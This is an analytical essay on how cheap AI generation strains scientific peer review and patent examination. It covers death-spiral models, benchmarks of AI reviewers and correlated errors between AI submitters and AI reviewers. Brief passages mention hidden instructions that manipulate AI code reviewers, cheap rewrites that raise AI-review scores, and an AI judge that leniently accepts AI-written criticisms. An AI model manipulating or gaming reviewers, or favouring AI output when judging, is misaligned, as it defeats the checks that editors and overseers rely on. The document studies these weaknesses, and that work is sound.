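Making polish easier to produce can also change what authors work on. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, model authors who divide their effort between substance and presentation. If reviewers give some credit for presentation, authors gain more from working on it when it takes less effort. A review process that once encouraged better research can then start to discourage it, even if reviewers judge as before. Bichler and Gopal suggest committing to judge the contribution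 first and disregard the polish. This makes selection less accurate, because presentation still carries some information about quality.

### The review death spiral

More submissions can make reviewing less accurate, which can attract still more submissions. Bergstrom and Gross (2026) model this cycle in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* and trace it to pressure to publish in high-impact journals, the growing number of journals, and journals' competition for reviewers. Liu and Tan (2026) use a version of the model in *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral* to study how AI affects the cycle.

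In their version, each author has one paper and knows its quality *q*, a number from 0 to 1. Most papers are mediocre, and the average quality is 0.29. The cycle works as follows.

1. An author gains *v* from an acceptance and pays *c* to submit. The author submits if *v* times the chance of acceptance is at least *c*.
2. Reviewers give the paper a score equal to *q* plus a random error, and the venue accepts a fixed share of submissions with the highest scores.
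3. If the share of authors who submit, *S*, exceeds the reviewers' capacity, *K*, the errors grow. Their variance becomes σ₀² × (1 + α × (*S*/*K* − 1)), where σ₀² is the variance without overload and α sets how quickly overload makes reviewing worse.
4. Larger errors give weak papers a better chance, so more authors submit, and *S* rises again.

The system settles when the number of submissions matches what authors expected. At a cost of 0.20, 53% of authors submit, and accepted papers have an average quality of 0.447. Liu and Tan gradually lower the cost to 0.08 to represent the spread of AI writing tools. Submissions rise slowly until the cost reaches about 0.12, when the state with moderate submissions disappears and almost everyone submits. In their scenario for the current trend, which also has slightly noisier reviewing, the average quality of accepted papers falls to 0.346.

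These figures imply that most of the loss comes from authors no longer holding back weak papers. In the model's healthy state, authors submit only the best 53% of papers, which raises average quality from 0.29 to about 0.41, and review adds another 0.04. After the collapse, authors submit everything, and review alone raises quality from 0.29 to 0.35. Acceptance is then less informative, but accepted papers are still better on average than papers drawn at random.

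Liu and Tan find that roughly halving the variance of reviewers' errors can rescue a collapsed review system, but doubling reviewer capacity can't, because even unhurried reviewers make enough errors to tempt weak authors to submit. They conclude that AI tools should make reviews more precise, not just faster. They also calculate that the damage from cutting submission costs is 1.8 times the benefit of an equal improvement in precision. This ratio is hard to interpret because they describe both changes as 0.15, but the error variance starts at only 0.06 and can't fall by that much.

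Liu and Tan's model leaves out editors' rejections without review, authors' replies and strategic reviewers, and they have not fitted it to any real venue. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* summarizes another model with a "capacity cliff", where a small increase in load causes long delays or thin reviews. The agreement between the two models is weak evidence that overload harms review, since both assume it does.

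ICLR's ratings offer a partial test. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated how much reviewers of the same paper agreed, then simulated each year's conference with a 32% acceptance rate. They define a paper's quality as what its reviewers' judgments have in common, so a paper "belongs" if it would rank in the top 32% over many independent reviews.

| Year | Papers reviewed | Accepted papers that belong | Top-tenth papers rejected |
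|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 65.7% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 64.8% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 58.5% | 25% |

Selection got worse as submissions grew. From 2023 to 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, but the papers' ratings moved closer together, so the same amount of disagreement decided more cases. The drop in 2027 was larger, at 5.4 points, and two changes the conference made account for 4.7 of them: it used about three reviews per paper instead of about four, and a rating scale with four levels instead of six. Overload did coincide with worse decisions, but the mechanism was different from the one in Liu and Tan's equation. The 2027 drop was also moderate for a year in which submissions more than doubled.

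### Trying again after a rejection

In the death spiral model, each paper is submitted once, but a rejected paper can go to another journal. If an unsound paper passes each independent review with probability 0.3, it fails three in a row with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so it gets through within three attempts with probability 0.657. In general, a paper that passes each independent review with probability *a* gets through within *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

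Sound items gain much less, because most pass the first time. Suppose there are again 10,000 items, of which 20% are unsound, and a reviewer accepts 30% of the unsound items and 90% of the sound ones.

| Attempts allowed | Unsound items accepted | Sound items accepted | Defect rate | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 90% | 7.7% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 51% | 99% | 11.4% | 12,200 |
| 3 | 66% | 99.9% | 14.1% | 13,260 |
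| 5 | 83% | Almost 100% | 17.2% | 14,435 |

With three attempts, the defect rate nearly doubles and reviewers do a third more work. Unsound items are a fifth of the total but take up a third of the reviews. To keep their overall chance of acceptance at 30%, each review would have to accept only 11% of them. Cheap submission makes retries more attractive, since another attempt is worthwhile whenever 0.3 times the value of acceptance exceeds the cost of the attempt.

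Real reviews are not fully independent. In 2021, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference sent 882 papers to two separate committees, whose average scores had a correlation of about 0.58, as Arbuzov and colleagues recount. A flaw that is obvious to one committee is often obvious to the next. Suppose half of the unsound items have a 50% chance of passing each review and the other half have a 10% chance. The average is still 30%, but 57% get through within three attempts, compared with 66% if every item had a 30% chance each time. Authors can raise that figure by revising the paper to suit its critics between attempts.

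Patent applicants can also try again after a final rejection by paying for continued examination. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that these requests "have ballooned" and attributes the 2026 trend partly to the office's success in reducing its backlog of new applications, not to AI. The 66% figure fits these requests poorly, because the case normally returns to the same examiner and the applicant often narrows the claims, which can make an unsound application sound. But acceptance by default still favours applicants who persist, because they need only one allowance.

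### How much of the patent evidence carries over

Patent examiners ran short of time, but an LLM can read a paper in minutes. At AAAI-26, LLM reviews cost less than a dollar per paper. Automated review would end the shortage if reading were the only scarce resource.

We can't use the 10 to 19 point rise in patent grant rates to predict how an LLM's accuracy depends on its computing budget, because the rise was measured among human examiners whose employer gave them less time. The patent study also can't show what happens when weak submissions surge, because Frakes and Wasserman relied on examiners at every grade receiving similar applications. The cost of a patent application also gives applicants a stronger reason to hold back weak work than someone with an automated paper writer has.

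When acceptance is the default, reviewers who skip laborious checks can let bad submissions through, as hurried examiners did when they skipped obviousness rejections. This problem does carry over to automated review, where the expensive check is repeating the experiments. Reading a FARS paper is cheap, but Tang and colleagues gave the system a cluster of 160 graphics processors (GPUs). If all of them ran throughout the 417 hours, each paper used about 400 GPU-hours. Even at a dollar per GPU-hour, repeating a paper's experiments would cost hundreds of times as much as AAAI's AI review. A reviewer that doesn't repeat them has no evidence that a result is false, so the paper passes by default.

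The errors that overload causes depend on whether the number of acceptances is fixed. The patent office has no fixed number of patents to grant, so hurried examiners can let the grant rate rise. At a conference that accepts about a third of its papers, the acceptance rate can't rise, so an unsound paper that gets in takes a place from another paper. Overload there produces false rejections as well as false acceptances.

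Liu and Tan expect AI reviewers to take on some of the laborious checks by running code, recalculating statistics and looking for leaks between training and test data. This should work best when submitters supply their code and the experiments are small. Some mathematical claims are also easy to check. Bichler and Gopal put selected steps of their own proofs into Lean, a program that verifies proofs, although other results in the paper rely on written arguments. Fabricated data are harder to detect, because a reviewer may have to contact a laboratory or repeat the study to find out whether anyone did the work.

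Automated reviewers must also be precise enough to discourage weak submissions. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which Tan co-wrote, tested whether AI reviewers make more comments on worse papers. The best system did so in 83% of pairs, but each pair matched a paper from a high-quality group with one from a low-quality group. Crowded conferences mostly have to decide on papers between those extremes. Reviewers that read only the text can add capacity but almost no precision. In an AI-run journal that Bichler and Gopal describe, such reviewers flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of 16 corrected versions.

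Bichler and Gopal distinguish checking whether a paper is correct, which AI can increasingly do at scale, from endorsing it as important. They argue that a journal's endorsement depends on people who are accountable for it and on standards that a research community controls. They don't assume that people judge importance better than AI does. The supply of accountable people doesn't grow when machine reading gets cheaper, so the shortage moves from reading to checking and deciding.

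### Fees, limits on retries and caps

A submission fee could discourage unsound submissions now that AI has made papers easier to produce. If acceptance is worth *v* to an author, and reviewers accept 30% of unsound papers and 90% of sound ones, as above, a fee between 0.3*v* and 0.9*v* would deter authors who know their work is unsound and still leave sound work worth submitting. Noisier reviewing narrows that range. With acceptance rates of 50% and 70%, it would run from 0.5*v* to 0.7*v*. In practice *v* also differs between authors, so a fee high enough to deter a rich laboratory from submitting a weak paper could prevent researchers at a poor university from submitting a strong one.

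Liu and Tan oppose fees for this reason, and author quotas because they favour established researchers. They add that limits on submissions treat symptoms and can't prevent a collapse. That claim is hard to reconcile with their own model, where a falling submission cost causes the collapse and a fee would raise that cost again. Their recovery experiment tested greater capacity and better precision, but not a higher cost. A fee might still be better at preventing a collapse than reversing one, because the model can have a healthy and a collapsed state at the same cost.

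Limiting resubmissions reduces the chance that unsound work eventually passes review. Allowing two attempts instead of three lowers that chance from 66% to 51%, while the chance for sound work falls by less than one percentage point. Allowing only one attempt lowers the chance for unsound work to 30% but permanently excludes a tenth of sound work. Such limits are hard to enforce across journals, and AI makes this harder. Wang and colleagues describe a demonstration that produced three differently worded versions of a paper in about two hours each, all below the warning level of text-similarity checks.

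Limiting how many papers each author can submit has not stopped the growth in submissions so far. ICLR set a limit of twenty per author for 2027 and still received more than twice as many papers as the year before. Few people write twenty papers for one conference, so the limit probably affected only a small share of submissions.

The preprint server arXiv, which screens papers without peer-reviewing them, chose a much lower limit. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), it announced a cap of two papers a month per submitter, which it called a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They reached 42,152 in October, *Times Higher Education* reported in November. That is a rise of 4.4%, compared with an average of about 3% a month over the previous two years. One month of data isn't enough to tell whether the cap works, since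 submissions might have risen faster without it. But the cap may have little effect, because most submitters may never have reached it and co-authors can take turns submitting.

*Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) proposes another way to reduce the load. Authors would agree to a lottery that rejects some papers before review, so that reviewers can judge the rest more accurately. By ICLR's figures, the 2027 conference would have had to reject about one paper in five unread to give each remaining paper 3.9 reviews instead of 3.1 with the same total effort. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, that many reviews per paper raises the share of accepted papers that deserve acceptance from 58.5% to only 60.8%.

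## What automated reviewers catch and miss

An AI reviewer can read every submission, so its value depends on how many real faults it finds and how many false ones it reports. Researchers have measured both for scientific papers, though seldom in the same study. The US patent office has published much less about its tools.

### How the AAAI-26 system reviewed a paper

The AI reviewer at AAAI-26 is a good example of a present-day system. Biswas and colleagues built it on GPT-5, an LLM from OpenAI, which donated the computing. Simply asking a model for a review gave poor results, so they divided the work into steps:

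1. The system converts the PDF into marked-up text, because the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. Later steps use both versions.
2. Five stages examine the paper's story (whether the evidence supports the main claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model can run Python code to check evaluations and correctness, and search the web to judge significance. Each stage receives the findings of the earlier ones.
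3. The model combines the findings into a draft review.
4. It compares the draft with the paper and lists unsupported claims, factual problems and unclear citations. Biswas and colleagues call this self-critique.
5. It revises the draft into the final review.

The team saved logs and reports from every stage so that people could audit them. They ran 30% of the papers through the five core stages and inspected the output before starting on the rest, and still finished within a day.

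A second OpenAI model then screened the reviews for offensive language, bias, missing sections and clues to authors' identities, and the team inspected every review it flagged. This model had no access to the papers, so it couldn't check whether the reviews' criticisms were true. The team also checked 1,356 citations in 100 randomly chosen reviews and found one mistake, a real paper credited to the wrong venue.

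The AI gave no recommendation, so its influence depended on how people judged its comments. Authors and committee members submitted 5,834 survey responses, each rating one human or AI review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with their largest lead (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. They did worse on overemphasizing minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

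The size of these gaps is uncertain because the mix of respondents differed between the two kinds of review. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and the overall averages pool everyone. Authors may also have resented human reviews that came with a low score, while AI reviews never came with one. Among committee members, whose preference for the AI reviews was weaker, 46.6% said the AI had found concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% said it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

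Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that an LLM had inserted into 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The table compares the system with a single prompt asking for a review.

| Kind of error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.7% |
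| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The full system missed over a third of the errors, and more than half of those about significance. The significance stage found 53.2% of the significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 44.8% of them. In written comments, survey respondents complained most often that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly.

### Expert ratings of AI and human criticisms

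A survey shows which reviews people liked, but not whether the criticisms were right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers, which took 469 hours. All the papers had appeared in *Nature* or its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and the journals had published the original human reviews. Three AI reviewers read each paper as first submitted, along with any supplementary files and code.

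The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and clear. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The composite measure in the last column is the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also chose the best and worst human review of each paper.

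| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human on the composite measure, even though its criticisms were wrong or unclear almost twice as often (13.8% against 7.7%). It made up for this by raising more important points and supporting them better. Its support was better partly because the AI reviewers were instructed to quote evidence for every point.

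The composite measure also favours reviewers who make a few well-chosen points. The AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap for the AI, but it also stopped the AI from adding minor points that would have lowered its average. The top-rated humans made 544 criticisms that passed all three tests, and GPT-5.2 made 259. Both totals count some criticisms twice because two scientists rated them. An editor with time for only five points might prefer GPT-5.2, but one who wants to know every serious problem would have learned more from the top-rated human.

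Significance is also the hardest quality to rate. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time but on its significance only 59.9%.

About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 81.8% of those correct. Reading code was one of their strengths. In a paper on simulating solids with neural networks, GPT-5.2 found that the text, the algorithm and the code left unclear which of two formulas the authors had used. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed, and admitted to not regularly checking code because it takes so long.

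The AI reviewers' most common weakness was not knowing a field's customs. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not releasing enough detail to reproduce the analysis, but research teams at CERN normally keep that material internal. AI reviewers also described things as missing from papers that contained them. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-quality paper had not accounted for a known bias in climate models, although the paper's methods section included an equation to correct for it. Authors can refute that kind of mistake by citing line numbers, but an unreasonable demand is harder to refute if the editor doesn't know the field either.

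The study can't provide a false acceptance rate, because the journals eventually published all 82 papers and the scientists rated criticisms rather than decisions to accept or reject.

### When an AI judged the reviews

Repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model would be expensive, so Kim and colleagues tested whether an AI could judge the criticisms instead. They used 908 criticisms that two scientists had already rated. Claude Opus 4.7's correctness ratings matched the experts' 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the experts' ratings matched each other.

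This result is weaker than it sounds because most of the criticisms were correct. The study's agreement figures imply that both experts accepted 743 criticisms, both rejected 36, and they split on 129. A judge that called every criticism correct would therefore have agreed with an expert about 89% of the time.

Another judge, GPT-5.4, rejected 5.5% of the criticisms that both experts had accepted (41 of 743), but it accepted 36% of those that both had rejected (13 of 36). It often accepted technical-sounding claims without checking them. In one case it endorsed a criticism that a paper's method was mathematically impossible, although the method included a correction for that problem.

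Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 was stricter with human criticisms and more lenient with AI ones. The evidence for leniency is stronger. AI reviewers wrote about 38% of all the criticisms (calculated from the study's accuracy figures), but 10 of the 13 that GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted. People wrote 29 of the 41 that it wrongly rejected, compared with about 25 expected from their share of the set, a difference that could easily be chance.

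Kim and colleagues used an AI judge to test twelve models, measuring how many of the best human criticisms each one also raised. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.2 raised 32.3% of these criticisms, while GPT-5.4 raised only 26.6%, partly because the models were limited to five criticisms. When GPT-5.4 could make up to fifteen, it raised 42.3%, and the AI judge still approved about 95% of the criticisms it made.

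### From SPOT to the 2026 benchmarks

A year earlier, AI reviewers looked much weaker. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 91 errors in 83 published papers. The papers' own authors had acknowledged each error in a correction, a retraction or a public reply. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of these errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were in the collection.

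In June 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported that the best configuration they tested, GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview, caught 71.6% of the errors they had inserted into papers from eight fields. OpenAIReview is a program that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% with a single prompt and without OpenAIReview, while the weakest model caught only 33.0% even with it. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the software around it. Pooling all six models' detections raised the total to 83.3%.

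The two tests differ in almost every respect, so their results don't show that AI reviewers became more than three times as good in a year.

| | SPOT (2025) | Nguyen and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the errors | Authors made them and later acknowledged them | An LLM wrote them into existing papers |
| Types of error | Many in figures, including 27 duplicated images | In equations and text |
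| What counts as a detection | The reported location matches and an LLM confirms that it is the same error | The quoted passage roughly matches and an LLM rates the explanation at least 3 out of 5 |
| Best reviewer | o3 in a single run | GPT-5.5 with a multi-step program |

Inserted errors may be easier to find than mistakes authors make themselves. Nguyen and colleagues warn that an LLM may write the sort of mistakes that other LLMs notice. An inserted error can also contradict the unchanged text around it, whereas an author who makes a mistake usually builds the rest of the argument on it. But some of the inserted errors that reviewers miss may not be real errors. When the team checked 40 inserted errors by hand, they considered only 33 clearly valid.

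GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview caught 85.2% of the flaws in experimental design and analysis but only 47.3% of small mathematical edits, such as a reversed sign or a changed subscript, even though these edits are easier to describe.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test on part of SPOT, using 29 errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science papers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) with a single prompt. The Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into segments and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 (89.7%).

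Jayaram and colleagues caution that these results are not directly comparable with SPOT's 21.1%, because their grader accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. The original test also included duplicated images, and o3's failure to find any of them lowered its overall score. With four attempts, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs. The newer models may also have seen the retraction notices in training. Even so, finding 26 of 29 real errors is strong evidence that AI can now check many proofs.

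The best systems score in a similar range on newer benchmarks. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports detection rates of 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports that AI review caught 71 of 100 errors in psychology papers.

Human reviewers have done much worse in similar tests. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes one trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. These trials used different papers and errors, so they don't show exactly how large the AI's advantage is. Published papers also suggest that human review misses a great deal. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues ran a GPT-5-based checker on papers that had passed review at NeurIPS. It flagged an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper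 for 2021 and 5.9 for 2025, although some may be false alarms.

The main gap in this evidence is that Nguyen and colleagues did not measure false alarms. A high detection rate means little if the reviewer objects to everything. In their separate test on conference papers, GPT-5.5 averaged 22 comments per low-quality paper and 16 per high-quality one. A conference that rejected every paper with a comment would reject nearly all of them, so the 71.6% can't be converted into a false acceptance rate without a rule for which comments matter.

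Users' reactions give some evidence of accuracy. In a public version of OpenAIReview, people voted on only 2.5% of the comments, with 407 votes in favour and 283 against. An LLM attributed 38.5% of the negative votes to false alarms and 17.3% to trivial points. Authors tried Google's tool before submitting to two conferences, and over 90% of those who answered a survey found it mostly or very helpful. But only 55.8% at one conference and 64.8% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

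### The patent office's tools

The US patent office uses AI to find documents and sort applications, not to decide whether to grant a patent. Its similarity search helps examiners find earlier patents that resemble an application even if they use different words. The automated search pilot, which produces a list of up to ten documents, had received only 169 petitions by 16 April 2026, while the office receives about half a million applications a year. An AI agent also classifies trademark applications.

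According to the acting commissioner, quoted by Graham, the examiner agents announced in October 2026 are meant to shorten review "because you can pick up the phone and have conversations". That claim does not show whether examiners would make fewer mistakes.

The office's published figures likewise cover how these tools work and how many people use them. They don't show how often the ten documents included the one that defeated a claim, or whether examiners with the tools grant fewer unsound patents. The first question would be fairly easy to study. If all 169 petitions led to usable cases, the office could estimate the answer to within about eight percentage points. A second examiner would need to search without seeing the list, since examiners may cite a document simply because the tool showed it to them.

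*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a test of a related task, in which models searched three million scientific papers and found fewer than a tenth of the hardest targets, though the models were not the newest. Such misses matter more in patent examination, where acceptance is the default, than in peer review.

It will also be hard to tell from patent quality alone whether the tools help. The expansion of AI search that GAO described coincided with heavier workloads, so the benefit from better tools and the harm from heavier workloads could mask each other.

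### Whether agents should replace human reviewers

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that software projects no longer need people to inspect most code changes. He says human review achieves less than its reputation suggests. Research at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly correct style, suggest small improvements and ask questions, and seldom catch deep logic errors. Yet developers at large companies spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review. An AI agent can read the whole file, its history and its tests, then write a fix and run it.

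Monperrus also argues that having people review all AI-written code is the worst arrangement. The code looks plausible and passes its tests, and checking it properly takes a lot of effort, so people approve it. Meanwhile, agents write more code and the queue grows. The patent evidence supports this part of his case, since examiners with less time per application granted more patents.

He would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. Agents would also refer any change they were unsure about to a human. He suggests preventing missed errors by requiring several independent agents to agree. He acknowledges that nobody has fully solved the problem of instructions hidden in code to manipulate the reviewer.

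Monperrus's evidence is weaker on whether agents catch what people miss. He relies heavily on SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair known problems in real software. Their success rate rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But each task describes the problem and comes with tests that confirm the repair, whereas a reviewer has to notice a fault that nobody has described. He also calls agents' reviews deterministic, but Son and colleagues found that models rarely reported the same errors when they read a paper again. Requiring several agents to agree helps only if they make different mistakes.

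Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that an automated system for reviewing scientific papers must preserve the variety of expert opinion and must not let authors raise their scores without improving the science. They report that current AI reviewers fail both conditions, because their reviews are too alike and an automatic rewrite costing about $0.25 raises a paper's score. Different people's mistakes partly cancel out, but a fault in a widely used model affects every paper it reviews. Even a system that met both conditions would not settle who is accountable for its decisions.

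The study also compared how well human and AI scores predicted which papers the ICLR conference accepted in 2026. It used 8,015 papers that had at least one human review and one AI review, with the AI reviews identified by a detection program. When an accepted paper was paired with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score in 82.2% of pairs and the higher average AI score in 71.0%. This is only weak evidence that people judge papers better than AI does. The people who made the decisions had read the human reviews, so the human scores helped to produce the outcome they predicted. The papers also had more human reviews than AI reviews on average, and averaging more scores reduces random error.

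Their practical demands are more persuasive. Before a conference lets AI influence its decisions, they want it to test whether authors can manipulate the system, show that false alarms are acceptably rare, and publish the prompts and model versions. The last demand conflicts with what happened at AAAI-26, where Biswas and colleagues named their model but withheld the exact prompts so that authors could not tailor papers to them. Giving the prompts to independent auditors in confidence could satisfy both concerns.

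The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Monperrus keeps people for risky decisions, and Baumann and colleagues accept AI for tasks such as spotting invented references, where a person can quickly confirm the result. But when human review is poor, Monperrus would remove it from routine work, while Baumann and colleagues would give reviewers better incentives. Removing human review is easier to defend in software, where tests can expose many mistakes, than in science, where an unsound result may stand for years.

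For scientific papers, the evidence supports adding AI reviewers but not letting them decide alone. They find errors that people miss, and people can discard their false alarms. If AI reviewers made the decision, those false alarms could lead to sound papers being rejected, and none of these studies measures how often that would happen.

Baumann and colleagues describe an experiment at NeurIPS 2026 that could show how much AI helps human reviewers. The conference randomly assigns volunteers to work without AI, with a general AI assistant, or with a structured one. Senior committee members then rate the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. The ratings will show which reviews these members consider better, but someone would have to check the papers themselves to find out whether the conference accepts fewer unsound ones.

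## When submitter and reviewer make the same mistakes

Requiring several AI agents to agree, as Monperrus suggests for software changes, does not protect against a blind spot they all share. Likewise, a single reviewer that misunderstands a requirement in the same way as the submitter will find nothing wrong.

A check's value depends on the reviewer's independence from the submitter as well as its accuracy. A reviewer that misses 5% of errors in a general test could miss a quarter of a particular submitter's errors if the two tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

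### Where shared mistakes come from

LLMs from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they can learn the same mistakes. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked seven models to write code for 500 security-critical tasks. All seven often left out a check when reserving memory. The program multiplies the number of items by the size of each, and without the check, it reserves too little space if the result is larger than the computer can store. Blain and Noiseux suspect that the models learned this from code on the internet, which usually lacks the check.

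Models can also lack the same knowledge. Zietsman (2026) planted one bug that broke a specialist rule in each of five short programs, then asked four AI models to review each program five times. One program accepted the external cause of an injury as the principal diagnosis, which medical coding rules forbid, and all four models missed this in every run. Another program swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap in every run, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the swapped figures as the official rule every time.

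A shared developer or base model makes the submitter and reviewer more likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two closely related Llama models from Meta both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

AI reviewers may also become more alike if developers train them on reviews written by other AI systems. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) found that such training narrowed the range of ratings and made reviews of the same paper more similar. The experiments covered only two rounds of training on one family of models and did not test whether the reviews became less accurate.

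Submitter and reviewer may also make the same mistakes because they share context. A reviewer that works in the same conversation as the submitter sees the submitter's reasoning and may follow it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found little sign of this when Claude Opus 4.6 looked for errors planted in its own work. It scored 28.6% in a fresh conversation and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. But asking for a second review in the original conversation lowered the score to 21.7%.

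It may matter more whether the reviewer has a separate statement of what the work should do. Zietsman argues that without one, AI review of AI code is circular, because the reviewer can compare the code only with itself. Some of Zietsman's own test programs accidentally included such a statement. Their comments originally gave the rule that the code broke, so the reviewer could find the bug by comparing the two. Zietsman had to remove the rules from the comments to test whether the reviewer could find the bugs without them.

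Finally, some cases are hard for everyone. Even two unrelated reviewers will both tend to catch obvious errors and miss subtle ones, so their mistakes correlate.

### The false agreement rate

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a formula for the rate of false agreement, where two reviewers both accept the same unsound item. The formula separates the effect of accuracy from the effect of correlation.

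For each unsound submission, *E*₁ is 1 if the first reviewer accepts it and 0 if the reviewer rejects it, and *E*₂ is the same for the second reviewer. The averages of *E*₁ and *E*₂ over all unsound submissions are the two false acceptance rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. Both reviewers accept a submission exactly when *E*₁ × *E*₂ = 1, so the false agreement rate, FA, is the average of that product.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − *p*₁*p*₂. Their correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives

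FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the false agreement that independent reviewers would produce, and the second is what correlation adds. FA can't exceed the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂, because the two reviewers can't jointly accept more unsound items than the stricter one accepts alone.

Suppose the false acceptance rates are 10% and 5%. The standard deviations are then 0.30 and about 0.218.

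| Correlation | Unsound items that both accept | Share of the better reviewer's false acceptances that the other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 makes false agreement five times as common as it would be if errors were independent. The relative increase is larger for more accurate reviewers. If each accepts only 1% of unsound items, they would falsely agree on 0.01% of them with independent errors and 0.31% with a correlation of 0.3, or 31 times as many.

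Suppose a submitter gets 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong, and a reviewer, working out each answer itself, would get 5% wrong. The reviewer approves a wrong answer whenever both make the same mistake. If their errors are independent, this happens on 0.5% of the questions, so the reviewer misses one in twenty of the submitter's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, it happens on 2.5% of the questions, and the reviewer misses one in four.

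When a question has more than two possible answers, the submitter and reviewer can give different wrong answers. The reviewer will then still object, though for the wrong reason. The number of errors that pass review therefore depends on how often the two give the same wrong answer.

### How often different models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered questions that mostly had ten options. The average there was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

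The random baseline makes these results look more surprising than they are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would mislead people too. But a reviewer that chooses the same wrong answer as the submitter will approve it, whatever caused them to choose it.

On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and sharing a base architecture added about 8 points. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues accounted for shared companies and architectures.

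They then used some of the models as judges, with each judge marking the other models' answers against its own. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underestimated stronger models, since a judge marks a correct answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

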